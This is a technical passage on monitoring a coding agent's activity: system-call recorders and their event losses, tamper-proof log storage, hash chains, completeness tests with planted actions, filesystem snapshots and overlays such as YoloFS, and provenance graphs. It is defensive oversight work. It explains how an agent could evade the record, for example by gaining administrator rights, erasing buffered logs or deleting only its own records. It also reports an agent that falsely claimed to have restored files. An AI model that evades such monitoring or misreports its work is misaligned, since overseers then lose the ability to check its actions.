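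eBPF lets a programmer attach small programs called probes to chosen points in the kernel. Before loading a probe, the kernel checks that it cannot run forever or use memory unsafely. A probe at the start of a system call can read the call's arguments, and one at the end can read the result. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) describes a recorder that uses both to log 80 kinds of system call, with every argument except the data the process reads or writes. Some designs discard failures immediately. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, keeps a read or write only if it transferred at least one byte. Discarding failures prevents false entries in O but loses the evidence of what the agent tried to do.

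*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, a security module that records operations at the points where the kernel calls such modules to check permissions. Its record of a write includes the time, the machine, and identifiers for the process and the file as they were at that moment. CamFlow runs after all the other security modules, so it doesn't record operations that they block. But it runs before the write itself, so a write that is allowed but then fails, perhaps because the disk is full, could still appear in the log. CamFlow also has to be built into the kernel, whereas eAudit works on most recent versions of Linux without modification.

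### What recording costs and how many events it loses

Pasquier and colleagues found that CamFlow added 2% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel and 11% to the time needed to run Postmark, a program that imitates a busy mail server. In tests of software common in cloud systems, one Redis database operation slowed the most, by 22%.

Sekar and colleagues' tests, which also counted missing events, change how to interpret those figures. They used Postmark and a script that repeatedly runs the small program *echo*, because they could work out in advance how many calls each should make. On a two-core machine, CamFlow lost about 66% of Postmark's file creations and deletions. When they timed Postmark at full speed, they got roughly the overhead that Pasquier and colleagues had reported, but CamFlow was dropping most events at that speed, which can make a recorder's overhead look low.

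The table gives Sekar and colleagues' results for seven recorders. Overhead is the collector's processor time as a share of the program's own.

| Recorder | Overhead, Postmark | Overhead, *echo* script | Events lost, Postmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% | none |
| CamFlow | 50% | 39% | about 66% |
| sysdig | 65% | 57% | about 60% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% | about 90% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% | about 90% |
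| Linux audit | 900% | 118% | none |
| ProvBPF | not measured | not measured | about 98% |

The overhead figures come from a newer 12-core machine, while the losses for CamFlow, ProvBPF and Linux audit come from the two-core machine. The measured overhead is too low for the recorders that were losing events, because they did less work than a complete record requires.

Linux audit lost nothing because it made the programs wait. On the two-core machine it slowed Postmark about eightfold and the *echo* script about fivefold. To capture everything with CamFlow, the researchers had to add pauses that slowed Postmark 16-fold and the script eightfold, while sysdig needed about a threefold slowdown. Losses fell steadily as the programs slowed, which is good evidence that the recorders lost events because they could not keep up.

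eAudit's own developers ran the comparison and chose the workloads. They had to run CamFlow and ProvBPF inside a virtual machine because both require particular kernel versions. They also acknowledge that Tetragon's designers may not have intended it for continuous logging. The exact ranking therefore deserves less weight than the size of the losses.

Postmark is also a harder test for these tools than most of what a coding agent does. Compiling the Linux kernel is closer to a build in the example, and sysdig recorded nearly all of it because a compiler mostly calculates and makes relatively few system calls. Tracee and Tetragon still lost a significant share of the record. eAudit lost nothing on any of seven workloads using up to 12 cores, including one that made about 17 million calls per second. It increased running times by about 18% on average, or 5.8% excluding the three workloads designed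 to make calls as fast as possible.

Much of eAudit's advantage comes from handling records in batches. On the 12-core machine, putting a message in the buffer shared with the collector took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the collector took about 2.9. Doing both for every call would cost 3.7 microseconds per call, which limits the recorder to a few hundred thousand calls per second. eAudit gathers about 100 records into each message and wakes the collector once every eight messages, so the cost per call is

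0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds.

Its records also average only 17 bytes, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for Linux audit. But batching keeps records in memory longer, and someone who takes over the machine can erase them there.

Linux audit can lose records too if its queue stays full for too long. Depending on its settings, the kernel then carries on silently, prints a warning or halts the machine. It counts the records it has discarded, and the command *auditctl -s* displays the total. Anyone relying on this log should note the total before and after the run. If it has risen at all, a missing record could concern any object the rules cover, so every such object not already in O goes into U. A total that hasn't risen doesn't prove that no records were lost, because an administrator can reset it.

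### Gaps in coverage

A recorder that never drops an event can still miss activity that doesn't pass the point where it records. For instance, a process can map a file into its memory and then change the file by writing to that memory, without making a *write* call. The log records the mapping but not the changes. Pasquier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from system calls whether or when a process writes to memory it shares in this way. CamFlow therefore treats anything that flows into the process as possibly flowing into the shared memory too. An investigator can likewise count every file that a process mapped with write permission as possibly changed.

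Linux programs can also do input and output asynchronously by putting requests in a queue shared with the kernel. The kernel carries them out without a separate *read* or *write* call for each. The audit system has a separate list of rules for these requests, so rules written for ordinary system calls do not cover them.

Some monitoring tools check the list of running processes at regular intervals instead of recording events as they happen. If a process lasts d seconds and the tool checks every s seconds, the tool has a d/s chance of catching it when d is smaller than s. A tool that checks once a second has a 2% chance of catching a command that finishes in 20 milliseconds. Wong and Chen measured a cross-platform collector of this type. It had the expected blind spot between samples, and it still made their three test workloads take 62.3% to 408.8% longer.

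A path such as */etc/hosts* may refer to a different file inside a container than outside it. The inode and device numbers in a Linux audit record help tell these files apart. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, which proposes a recorder for individual containers, notes that the audit systems built into host machines often record too little detail about what containers do.

Some gaps are deliberate, because CamFlow can be set to record only selected files, programs or users to keep the log smaller. A log filtered to answer one question can be useless for another. An investigator needs every flow into a file to learn where its contents came from, but needs every flow out of the file that held a leaked password to learn where the password went.

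A local recorder doesn't cover what happens on other machines. When the agent uses its cloud token, the virtual machine's log shows a connection to the provider, but the request itself is encrypted. If the agent has copied the token to another computer, later requests from there won't appear in the virtual machine's log. Investigators can look for both kinds of request in the provider's access log. The same applies to the build service, which may run the agent's code on a machine where nobody has installed a recorder.

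### Who has to be trusted

A record counts as evidence only if the kernel reported the event correctly, the collector passed the report on and the store kept it unchanged. On Linux, an administrator can interfere with all three steps, so the record's value as evidence depends heavily on whether the agent could have gained administrator rights. If the developer's account can use *sudo* without a password, or can control Docker, every log on the virtual machine is inside the agent's change limit.

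An agent without administrator rights has far fewer ways to tamper with the audit record. According to openSUSE, which publishes a version of Linux, the audit reports belong to the administrator, who alone can remove them. This makes them safer than a transcript in the developer's home folder. The administrator can also lock the audit rules until the machine restarts, and the kernel then refuses and records any attempt to change them.

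A kernel that reports false information is harder to detect, because every recorder on the machine relies on the kernel for its information. Pasquier and colleagues suggest using a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores fingerprints of the software a machine loads. Another computer can compare these with the expected fingerprints. A match shows that the machine started the right kernel, but that kernel could still contain a flaw that the agent exploits later.

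The simplest protection for the store is to put it on another machine. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes sending all audit data off each machine immediately. The receiving machine should be append-only, so that the virtual machine can add records but can't change or delete them. Then even an agent that becomes administrator on the virtual machine can't alter or delete the records that have already arrived. It can still stop the collector or send false records, so any records sent after it becomes administrator deserve little trust.

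Records still waiting in memory at that moment are also at risk. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar timed known attacks that gain administrator rights on Linux. The three fastest gained those rights and shut down the logger in 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds. Under heavy load, records waited between 1 and 10 seconds in Linux audit and sysdig, and typically about 75 milliseconds in eAudit. An attacker could therefore erase the evidence of the break-in before it left the machine.

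The same researchers found that eAudit's typical delay was much longer on an almost idle machine, at 7 seconds. Each processor core keeps its own batch of records, and an idle core never sends its batch on. This matters for a coding agent because its machine may be nearly idle while it waits for the model's next response. Mishra and Sekar's improved version, WinSeal, lets active cores send on the batches of idle ones. It cut the typical delay to under 1 millisecond under heavy load and 3.6 milliseconds when idle, but raised average overhead from 8.4% to 9.5%. *HardLog* proposes storing the most critical records on a separate, specialized hardware device before the machine continues, which removes the delay for those records.

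### Hash chains and what they prove

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers one record and the previous fingerprint. If r₁, r₂, ..., rₙ are the records and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

starting from a fixed value h₀. Anyone who changes record 50 also changes h₅₀, which changes h₅₁ and every fingerprint after it. To check the log, an investigator recalculates the chain and compares the result with a copy of hₙ kept on another machine. The separate copy is essential because someone who could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate all its fingerprints.

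Another approach uses secret keys. The recorder gives each record an authentication code that nobody can calculate without the key, then derives a new key from the old one and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine gets the current key but can't use it to recover earlier keys and forge codes for earlier records. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a Linux-based platform that seals its log this way at regular intervals. Entries made since the last seal are not yet protected.

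WinSeal gives every record its own code and sequence number. If a record disappears, the investigator can see the gap in the numbers and still check every later record. In the earlier systems that Mishra and Sekar examined, losing one record made all later ones impossible to verify. These codes raised WinSeal's average overhead from 9.5% to 15%.

None of these methods can show that a log was complete when the recorder wrote it. Suppose two runs are identical except that in one, the agent reads the private key by a route the recorder doesn't cover. The recorder produces the same records r₁ to rₙ in both runs, so the chain and its final fingerprint are also the same, and no calculation on the chain can tell the runs apart. Sequence numbers don't help either, because an event that never reached the recorder never received a number.

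A hash chain also cannot detect a record that was false when it was written. If a faulty collector logs the wrong path, or a program falsely reports that it ran tests, the hash function processes the false statement like any other. The chain proves only that nobody has altered the statement since.

### Testing completeness with planted actions

Sekar and colleagues could measure lost events because they knew how many calls their test programs should make. An administrator can apply the same idea to the developer's virtual machine by planting harmless actions during the run and looking for them in the log afterwards. For example, a script could open 300 marker files that nothing else uses, at random times over the 48 hours. The script should start these actions the same way, and under the same account, as the agent's commands, so that the same recording rules apply. The administrator should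 keep the list of planted actions on another machine.

After the run, the administrator searches the final store for each action, since a record can get lost at any point before reaching it. An action counts as recorded only if its entry has the right file, operation and result.

Suppose that all 300 are there. If the recorder misses each action of this kind independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

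(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The limit is therefore about 1%. If the true miss rate were higher, the chance of a perfect score would have been less than 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n when n trials produce no failures. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With one action missing out of 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

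With a limit of 1%, if the agent opened 100,000 files, as many as 1,000 of those openings could still be missing from a log that passed the test. Losses also tend to come in bursts when the machine is busy, so they aren't independent. Planting all 300 actions in one quiet minute would show little about the other 48 hours. Planting them at random times could still underestimate the losses, because the agent's own actions cluster in the busy periods when losses are most likely, so it is better to plant more actions while builds and tests are running.

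The result applies only to the kinds of action that were planted. Suppose all 300 planted actions are ordinary file openings, and the recorder misses each one with probability p. The chance of a perfect score is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰, whether the recorder catches every change made through mapped memory or none of them. Planting more file openings would lower the limit on p but provide no information about the miss rate for mapped changes.

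Each kind of action therefore needs its own test. In the example, these kinds include opening, changing, renaming and deleting files, mapped and asynchronous writes, very short processes, network connections and actions inside containers. Requests made with the cloud token also need a test, in which the administrator looks for them in the provider's log. Running many tests makes it more likely that a bad recorder passes one by luck. If the recorder had a true miss rate of 1% for each of ten kinds, and each test used 300 actions, there would be about a 40% chance that it missed nothing in at least one test. Planting about 530 actions of each kind reduces that chance to 5%.

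Checking the log for planted actions measures how often records are lost by accident. An agent that deleted only the records of its own actions would leave the planted ones in place, and the log would still pass the test, so protection against deliberate deletion has to come from the separate append-only store.

Suppose the log passed the test for file openings and contains no opening of the private key. If the agent had opened the key in the ordinary way, the chance of finding no record would have been at most about 1%. The chance that it did open the key also depends on the other evidence. An investigator who previously put that chance at 50% should now put it at about 1% or less. One who had reason to put it at 90%, perhaps because the agent ran an installation script known to steal keys, should still put it at up to about 8%, and replacing the key would be sensible.

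## Comparing the filesystem before and after

Comparing the disk before and after a run can reveal changes that no log recorded, although it doesn't identify their cause.

### Fingerprints against a baseline

The simplest comparison uses hashes. Before the run, a script hashes every file and saves the list of paths and hashes as a baseline. Afterwards, it makes a second list. A path only in the second list is a new file, a path only in the first is a deleted file, and a path with different hashes in the two lists is a changed file. A renamed file appears as a deletion and a creation with the same hash.

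The baseline, like a log, should be kept on another machine. If the agent might have gained administrator access, the second scan should also run on that machine, using a copy of the disk, because a kernel the agent had tampered with could return the old contents of changed files to the scanning program.

It is tempting to save time by skipping files whose size and modification time are the same as before. But a program can set the modification time of any file its account owns, so a match proves little. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe a research assistant that doesn't accept such matches as proof. It compares fingerprints of its working folder before and after each command the agent runs, and labels each link between a command and a file:

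- **Observed:** a tool named the file, or the comparison found the change.
- **Inferred:** the comparison found the change, but a neighbouring step could have been responsible.
- **Declared:** only the model asserted the link.

The program scans at most 20,000 files per comparison and doesn't fingerprint files over 512 MB. When it reaches a limit, it marks the step as incomplete. A developer's home directory can easily hold more than 20,000 files, and an investigator should treat any files the scan skipped as part of U.

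### Snapshots and overlays

A fingerprint can't restore a file's old contents. A full copy of the disk could, but making one is slow. Filesystems such as Btrfs and ZFS offer copy-on-write snapshots instead. After a snapshot, the filesystem writes changes to new blocks and leaves the existing ones in place, so the snapshot and the current state share every block that hasn't changed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) reports that a Btrfs snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, whereas copying a folder can take up to 10 seconds.

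An overlay keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files. Linux's OverlayFS combines a read-only base and a writable upper layer and presents them as one folder. The first time a process writes to a base file, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper layer, and later writes go to the copy. If a process deletes a base file, OverlayFS hides the original by adding a marker called a whiteout to the upper layer. A reviewer can then accept the changes by applying the upper layer to the base, or reject them by deleting the upper layer.

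When several people or programs write to the same folder, comparing ordinary snapshots from before and after the run can turn up files that only the developer changed. It can also miss files that the agent changed and then restored. If the agent instead works in an overlay while the developer works on the base, every change in the upper layer came from the agent's processes.

### Four files in the example

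Suppose the agent does four things in the repository during its 48 hours. It edits *parser.py*. It creates *dump.txt* and deletes it ten minutes later. It changes *config.ini* and then puts the old contents back. It also reads *keys.env* without changing it. Each method finds different traces afterwards:

| File (invented) | Fingerprints | Linux timestamps | Overlay's upper layer |
|---|---|---|---|
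| *parser.py*, edited | different | new change time | changed copy |
| *dump.txt*, created and deleted | no trace | new modification time on the folder only | no trace |
| *config.ini*, changed and restored | same as before | new change time | copy with the original contents |
| *keys.env*, only read | same as before | possibly a new access time | no trace |

Linux updates a file's change time, which is separate from its modification time, whenever the file's contents, permissions or owner change, and an ordinary account can't set it to a chosen value. If a file's fingerprint is unchanged but its change time is new, someone may have changed the contents and restored them, or may only have changed the permissions. The folder's new modification time shows that a file was added, removed or renamed there, but not which one. *dump.txt* has no whiteout because the base never contained it.

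Access times are poor evidence of whether an agent read a file. By default, Linux updates a file's access time only if the file has changed since the last recorded access or if that access was more than a day ago. The scan can also overwrite access times, so the script should save the timestamps before it opens any files.

More frequent snapshots narrow the gaps. An hourly snapshot has about a 17% chance (10/60) of catching *dump.txt*. A snapshot after every command would catch it if the agent created and deleted it in separate commands, but not if one script did both.

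### Provenance kept by the filesystem

A filesystem can also record each file's provenance, meaning how the file came about. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a Harvard system that did this automatically on Linux. In one example, the command *sort a > b* sorts file *a* and saves the result as *b*. PASS attaches the program, its command line and its settings to the new process. When the process reads *a*, PASS adds *a* to the process's inputs. When the process writes *b*, PASS links *b* to the process, and so to *a*.

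PASS gave an investigator evidence that a process had read a file, which comparing the filesystem before and after can't provide. But it saved a process's history with the files the process wrote, so a program that read a private key, sent it over the network and wrote nothing would leave no saved record. PASS also didn't create provenance for files that arrived over the network. If a process overwrote a file, PASS kept the old version's provenance but not its contents.

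PASS doesn't follow data inside a process, so it treats everything a process has read as a possible source of what the process writes. The team was surprised to find the program *mount* in the history of simple sorted files, which happened because a standard Linux library reads a list of mounted disks that *mount* updates.

In a test with 2,500 files of 4 KB, recording this provenance made creating, reading and writing take about two to three times as long and added 17% to 33% to the disk space used. With a single 100 MB file, the slowdown was only 2% to 15%.

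The group's later paper, *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues), argues that records from a single level of the system are not enough. PASS works at the level of system calls, whereas K-Dense BYOK works at the level of tool calls. For each action, K-Dense BYOK writes one log line with the tool, its inputs, the model and the fingerprints of the files read or written. The agent has no tool for writing to this log, but the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, so a shell command under the same account could presumably alter it.

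### How YoloFS holds back and records changes

Zhong and colleagues built the YoloFS filesystem after studying public reports of file misuse. It combines an overlay with a history of what happened in it, and it covers the whole disk, not just the project folder. When the agent runs a command, YoloFS stages every file change, keeping it separate from the real files until the user commits it, and the agent can't commit its own changes.

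Three structures make this work:

- A file store holds the contents of new and changed files under numbers instead of paths.
- An override tree in memory maps each changed path to a file in the store, to a file in the base, or to nothing if the agent deleted it.
- A journal on disk gets a new entry each time the override tree changes.

YoloFS keeps file contents separate from paths, so renaming a base file only changes the tree. OverlayFS copies the whole file to the upper layer when a process renames it.

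By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command opens a staged file for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. The agent sees a list of the files that its command changed and can return, or "travel", to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned steps, whereas rolling back a ZFS filesystem discards everything after the chosen snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

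The journal would show more of the four example files than the table does. It would have an entry for *parser.py*, two for *dump.txt* (its creation and its deletion), and one for *config.ini*, because the agent opened that file for writing. If the agent changed and restored *config.ini* in separate commands, YoloFS would still have both versions. The summary that the user reviews lists only net changes, so an investigator needs the journal itself. The investigator needs to copy it before anyone aborts the session, because aborting clears the journal and the file store.

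Staging can't undo a read, so YoloFS also controls access through a system called progressive permission. Each path can have one of five rules: allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask before writing. A path without its own rule inherits one from the nearest folder above it. When a process tries to access a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the process and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer once or set a rule for the future. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

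The journal records these questions and every refusal, but not reads that a rule already allows. A read of the private key would therefore appear if it led to a question or a refusal. If the developer has allowed reading in the repository, a read of *keys.env* would still be missing from the record.

### What the YoloFS tests found

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, while others hid the damage behind several layers of scripts or in compiled programs. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the files in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder. YoloFS still held those changes back, so the user could have rejected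 them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other.

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to notice. A real build can change thousands of files, and one wrong deletion would be much harder to spot among them. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better with or without YoloFS. It is more useful to an investigator that the changes stayed available for review in all 11 tasks, including the three where the agent saw nothing wrong.

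The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| Setup | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the number of times Claude Code needed the user, but Codex did just as well with its ordinary sandbox. The test program approved everything and chose "don't ask again" where it could, so the results don't show whether people would make good decisions when YoloFS prompts them.

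YoloFS had little effect on speed. It read and wrote a 1 GB staged file at speeds within 2% of those of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. OverlayFS was 12% to 23% slower for writes and for reads of data already in memory. In a test that set up, edited and repeatedly built the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched Ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

The difference between YoloFS and OverlayFS matters more in long runs. OverlayFS needs a new layer for each snapshot, and in these tests it failed at about 50. YoloFS handled hundreds of snapshots without slowing ordinary file operations, because it looks up files in a single current tree regardless of the history's length. But commits take longer as the number of snapshots grows. An agent that works for 48 hours could run thousands of commands, more than these tests covered.

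### AgentFS and systems that branch or roll back

AgentFS, made by the database company Turso, stores the overlay's upper layer in an SQLite database. An investigator can list new, modified and deleted files or search the session with database queries. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* explains that the overlay covers the working directory, but the agent can write directly to a few other folders, including */tmp* and *~/.npm*, where a common package installer keeps its cache. This contradicts Turso's *Audit Filesystem Changes*, which describes AgentFS's record as "complete visibility into agent behavior". If the shared package cache in the example were in *~/.npm*, the agent could change a library there without the change appearing in AgentFS's list.

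Several other designs from 2026 help agents try different solutions and return to an earlier state. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which gives each attempt its own overlay. The first attempt to succeed can commit its changes, which invalidates the others. DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, saves the memory of running processes along with the files, so a program doesn't resume with outdated information about the disk. They report that saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent would be waiting for the model anyway, and returning to one takes 1.86 milliseconds on average.

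Published speeds for BranchFS vary a lot with the test. Wang and Zheng measured reads at up to 82% of normal speed, using large requests and a shortcut for unmodified files. Zhong and colleagues used small requests on a staged file and measured speeds as low as 7% of normal. A coding agent does both kinds of reading, so neither figure alone predicts how fast BranchFS would be in that use.

These systems can also destroy evidence. BranchFS deletes the layer of a failed attempt, and DeltaBox removes snapshots that the agent's search can no longer return to. But an abandoned attempt may have read a password or sent a request to another machine. Anyone who might need to investigate later should save the layers and snapshots before the system removes them.

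### Relying on Git

Developers already have a history of their code in Git. Its commits form a hash chain, so an investigator with a separate copy of the history can detect changes to old commits. Git can also help with recovery. Among the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% involved damage that was easy to undo, for instance with a Git command.

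But Git has large gaps as a record of what an agent changed. It covers only files that someone has committed. Developers usually exclude large files and files with passwords, and Git doesn't cover anything outside the repository. Its history is in an ordinary folder called *.git*, which the agent can delete or overwrite. The commands *git reset --hard* and *git clean* can destroy uncommitted work that Git can't restore. An earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues describes an agent that claimed to have restored files that nobody had committed.

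The undo features in agent programs don't fill these gaps. The same version of the paper found that Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot tracked changes made with their built-in tools but missed changes made by shell commands. Gemini and OpenCode relied on Git. In 22 of the 290 reports, there was no record anyone could use to check or undo the changes.

Even undoing a commit may not restore everything. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) made a commit during a merge and then undid it with Git's "soft reset", but this did not restore Git's record of the unfinished merge.

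Git can also give each agent a separate working copy, called a worktree, which would keep the agent's edits apart from the developer's. However, *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that a worktree duplicates every file, even those the agent never changes, and that Git handles large binary files poorly.

### Databases, remote services and shared folders

A fingerprint of a database file shows that something in the database changed, but not which records. If the database runs on another machine, the comparison doesn't cover it. To compare the contents, an investigator needs a copy of the records from before the run.

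Even a comparison of records can mislead. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool created a table in an SQLite database and another writer then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but the database looked exactly as it had at the start. In another test, SQLite left an empty internal table behind after the tool deleted its own table, so a careful comparison would have found a trace.

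*Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer that can branch and compare files and several kinds of database together. The layer made database queries 1.12 to 1.75 times slower than on the same databases without versioning. The comparison relies on every query going through the layer, so it can miss what an agent does if the agent has a password for connecting directly to the database.

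An overlay on the virtual machine can't hold back requests to other machines. When the agent uploads a file to a storage bucket or pushes a commit to the build service, the effect is immediate, and discarding the overlay doesn't reverse it. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this limit in BranchFS and suggest holding back network actions until the agent commits, but they have not built this. For the buckets in the example, the investigator would need the provider's access log or, if the developer had turned on versioning, the older copies the provider kept.

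Shared folders also make it risky to act on a comparison. If the agent changes one paragraph of a file and the developer later changes another, the difference from the baseline includes both edits. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo the first edit in such a case. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later edit. A second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The third compared the original, the agent's version and the current file, and could undo the agent's edit while keeping the later one. If the two edits overlapped, it left the conflict for someone to resolve.

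Giving the agent a separate overlay prevents this confusion while the work is in progress, but the edits still have to be merged at the end. YoloFS leaves any conflicts between them for other systems to resolve.

### Why cost depends on the amount of changed data

The time needed to compare fingerprints depends on the size of the disk. At 500 MB per second, reading 200 GB takes just under seven minutes. The script has to do this once before the run and once afterwards, whether the agent works for ten minutes or 48 hours.

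With copy-on-write, the overhead depends mostly on how much data changes. BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds to create a branch, whether the base held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes also took about 0.3 milliseconds, and committing 1 MB took 2.1 milliseconds. Time the agent spends waiting for the model's responses adds no overhead.

In the code-repair tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, each step changed about 0.005% of the filesystem's data on average. On a 20 GB filesystem, that would be 1 MB per step. Saving only the changes from 1,000 steps would take about 1 GB, whereas 1,000 full copies would take 20 TB. A coding agent that frequently rebuilds a large program would change more.

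The size of each copy also affects how much storage is needed. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* gives the example of a 10 GB project in which 1 MB of changes takes up about 1 MB. This holds only if the changed files are small, because AgentFS copies the whole file on the first write. Changing one line in a 2 GB file would add 2 GB. DeltaBox avoids this by copying only the blocks that change.

Frequent snapshots make storage depend on the length of the run again. If an agent rewrites the same 10 MB file 1,000 times, a plain overlay needs only 10 MB, because each version replaces the last. A system that takes a snapshot before every rewrite and keeps every version needs about 10 GB. Reads can also slow down as layers build up. *TClone* (2026) reports that with 50 layers, the time for a first read of unmodified data rose from about 1.3 to 5.7 milliseconds.

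An administrator can delete older snapshots to save space, but each deletion leaves a longer interval in which the agent could have changed a file and restored it unnoticed.

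## Following effects through processes and files

Comparing the disk before and after the run can show that a program is new, but not that it contains the agent's code. To find that out, an investigator has to link recorded events into chains, for example from the agent to a source file, from that file to a compiler, and from the compiler to the finished program.

### Turning events into a graph

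King and Chen built BackTracker at the University of Michigan in 2003 to investigate break-ins by linking events in this way. An administrator gives BackTracker a suspicious file or process, and the tool searches backwards through a log of system calls for everything that could have affected it.

The result is a provenance graph, whose points are processes, files and network connections and whose arrows are events that could have carried information from one to another. When a process reads a file, an arrow runs from the file to the process, and when it writes to a file, the arrow runs the other way. An arrow also runs from each process to every child it starts. King and Chen left out events that give an intruder little control, such as listing a folder. If they had included those, a process that listed the shared folder */tmp* would depend on every program that had ever created, renamed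 or deleted a file there.

Each arrow has a time, because a process can't use something written after it finished reading. Object B has a time-ordered dependency on object A if there is a chain of arrows

A → x₁ → x₂ → ... → B

in which every arrow is later than the one before it. Suppose the developer's formatting tool reads *utils.py* at 10:00, the agent changes that file at 10:05, and the tool writes *style.txt* at 10:10. The arrows lead from the agent to *utils.py*, to the tool and to *style.txt*, but their times are 10:05, 10:00 and 10:10. They are out of order, so *style.txt* doesn't depend on the agent. If a test program reads *utils.py* at 10:06 and writes *report.html* at 10:07, *report.html* does.

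In one real break-in, a day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Searching backwards from an altered login program narrowed this to 5,281 objects, and filters reduced those to 24, few enough to see how the intruder had got in. The chain of events included one of the researchers noticing a strange file and running it out of curiosity.

Some of the filters, such as hiding files that no process wrote during the period, can't break a chain, but others can. BackTracker ignored the file where the shell keeps its command history, because every new shell reads it and so appears to depend on every earlier one. Ignoring it is reasonable when the goal is to find one intruder's way in, but an investigator listing everything an agent influenced might miss a real effect that way.

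### Searching forward from the agent

With an agent, the investigator usually knows the starting point and wants to know what its output reached. A forward search finds this in four steps:

1. Sort the events by time.
2. Mark the agent's process.
3. Take the next event. If its source has a mark and its target doesn't, mark the target and note the event.
4. Repeat step 3 until the end of the log.

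One pass is enough, because a later event can't affect an earlier one. The investigator can use the noted events to trace any marked object back to the agent.

Long-lasting events need extra care. BackTracker, for example, treats the mapping of a file into memory as one event that lasts until the process exits. If a process maps a file in hour 2 and the search marks the process at hour 5, the search should also mark the file at hour 5. It therefore has to keep a list of unfinished events and check it whenever it marks a new object.

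If the log recorded every flow of information, the marked objects include everything the agent changed or influenced, and usually many other objects. An investigator can tell which objects the agent touched by looking at the arrow that leads into each one. If the arrow comes from the agent, or from a process that the agent started directly or through other processes, the agent touched the object. Otherwise, the agent at most influenced it. The search doesn't list what the agent read, because reading carries information towards the agent. To find what the agent read, the investigator needs the arrows that point into the agent's processes.

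Chains can also break when information travels by a route the log doesn't record. King and Chen give the example of an intruder who steals a password and later logs in with it. The log contains the theft and the login, but nothing that links them. An agent that read a password in hour 3 and used it from another computer in hour 30 would leave the same gap.

The build service raises a similar problem because it may run on another machine. The virtual machine's log then ends at a network connection, and the build service's log begins with one. If the build service logs the fingerprint of the commit it built, the investigator can use that fingerprint to join the two graphs.

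### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden, the eBPF recorder by Cui and colleagues, marks objects inside the kernel while the agent is working, so nobody has to search a log afterwards. It starts by marking the agent's process and then applies four rules:

- Process to child: a marked process passes its mark to every process it starts.
- Process to file: when a marked process writes to a file, the file gets a mark.
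- File to reader: when a process reads from a marked file, the process gets a mark.
- Exiting child to parent: when a marked process ends, the process that started it gets a mark.

Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a chain of events that they had planned in advance:

| Step | Event | Rule | New mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts *agent_task.sh* | process to child | *agent_task.sh* |
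| 2 | *agent_task.sh* writes *intermediate_config.tmp* | process to file | the file |
| 3 | *agent_task.sh* starts *mv*, which renames the file *target_cpuinfo* | process to child | *mv* |
| 4 | *file_monitor.sh*, a script unrelated to the agent, starts *cat* | none | none |
| 5 | *cat* reads *target_cpuinfo* | file to reader | *cat* |
| 6 | *cat* ends | exiting child to parent | *file_monitor.sh* |
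| 7 | *file_monitor.sh* writes *monitor.log* | process to file | *monitor.log* |

The file keeps its mark in step 3 because Agent-Warden attaches marks to the inode, which stays the same when a file's name changes. Without the last rule, the chain would stop at *cat*, because programs like it often return output through a pipe, a direct channel between two processes that Agent-Warden doesn't record. The rule therefore assumes that a child process has passed something back.

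The researchers ran this chain 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two machines with different types of processor. All 120 runs produced the complete chain. They also recorded the workload with Langfuse, which traces events inside an agent program. Its trace had no link from the renamed file to *file_monitor.sh*, because nobody had set up that script to report to Langfuse. The 120 successes show that the rules work reliably on this chain, but they are weak evidence of how the rules would handle the variety of things an agent does in two days.

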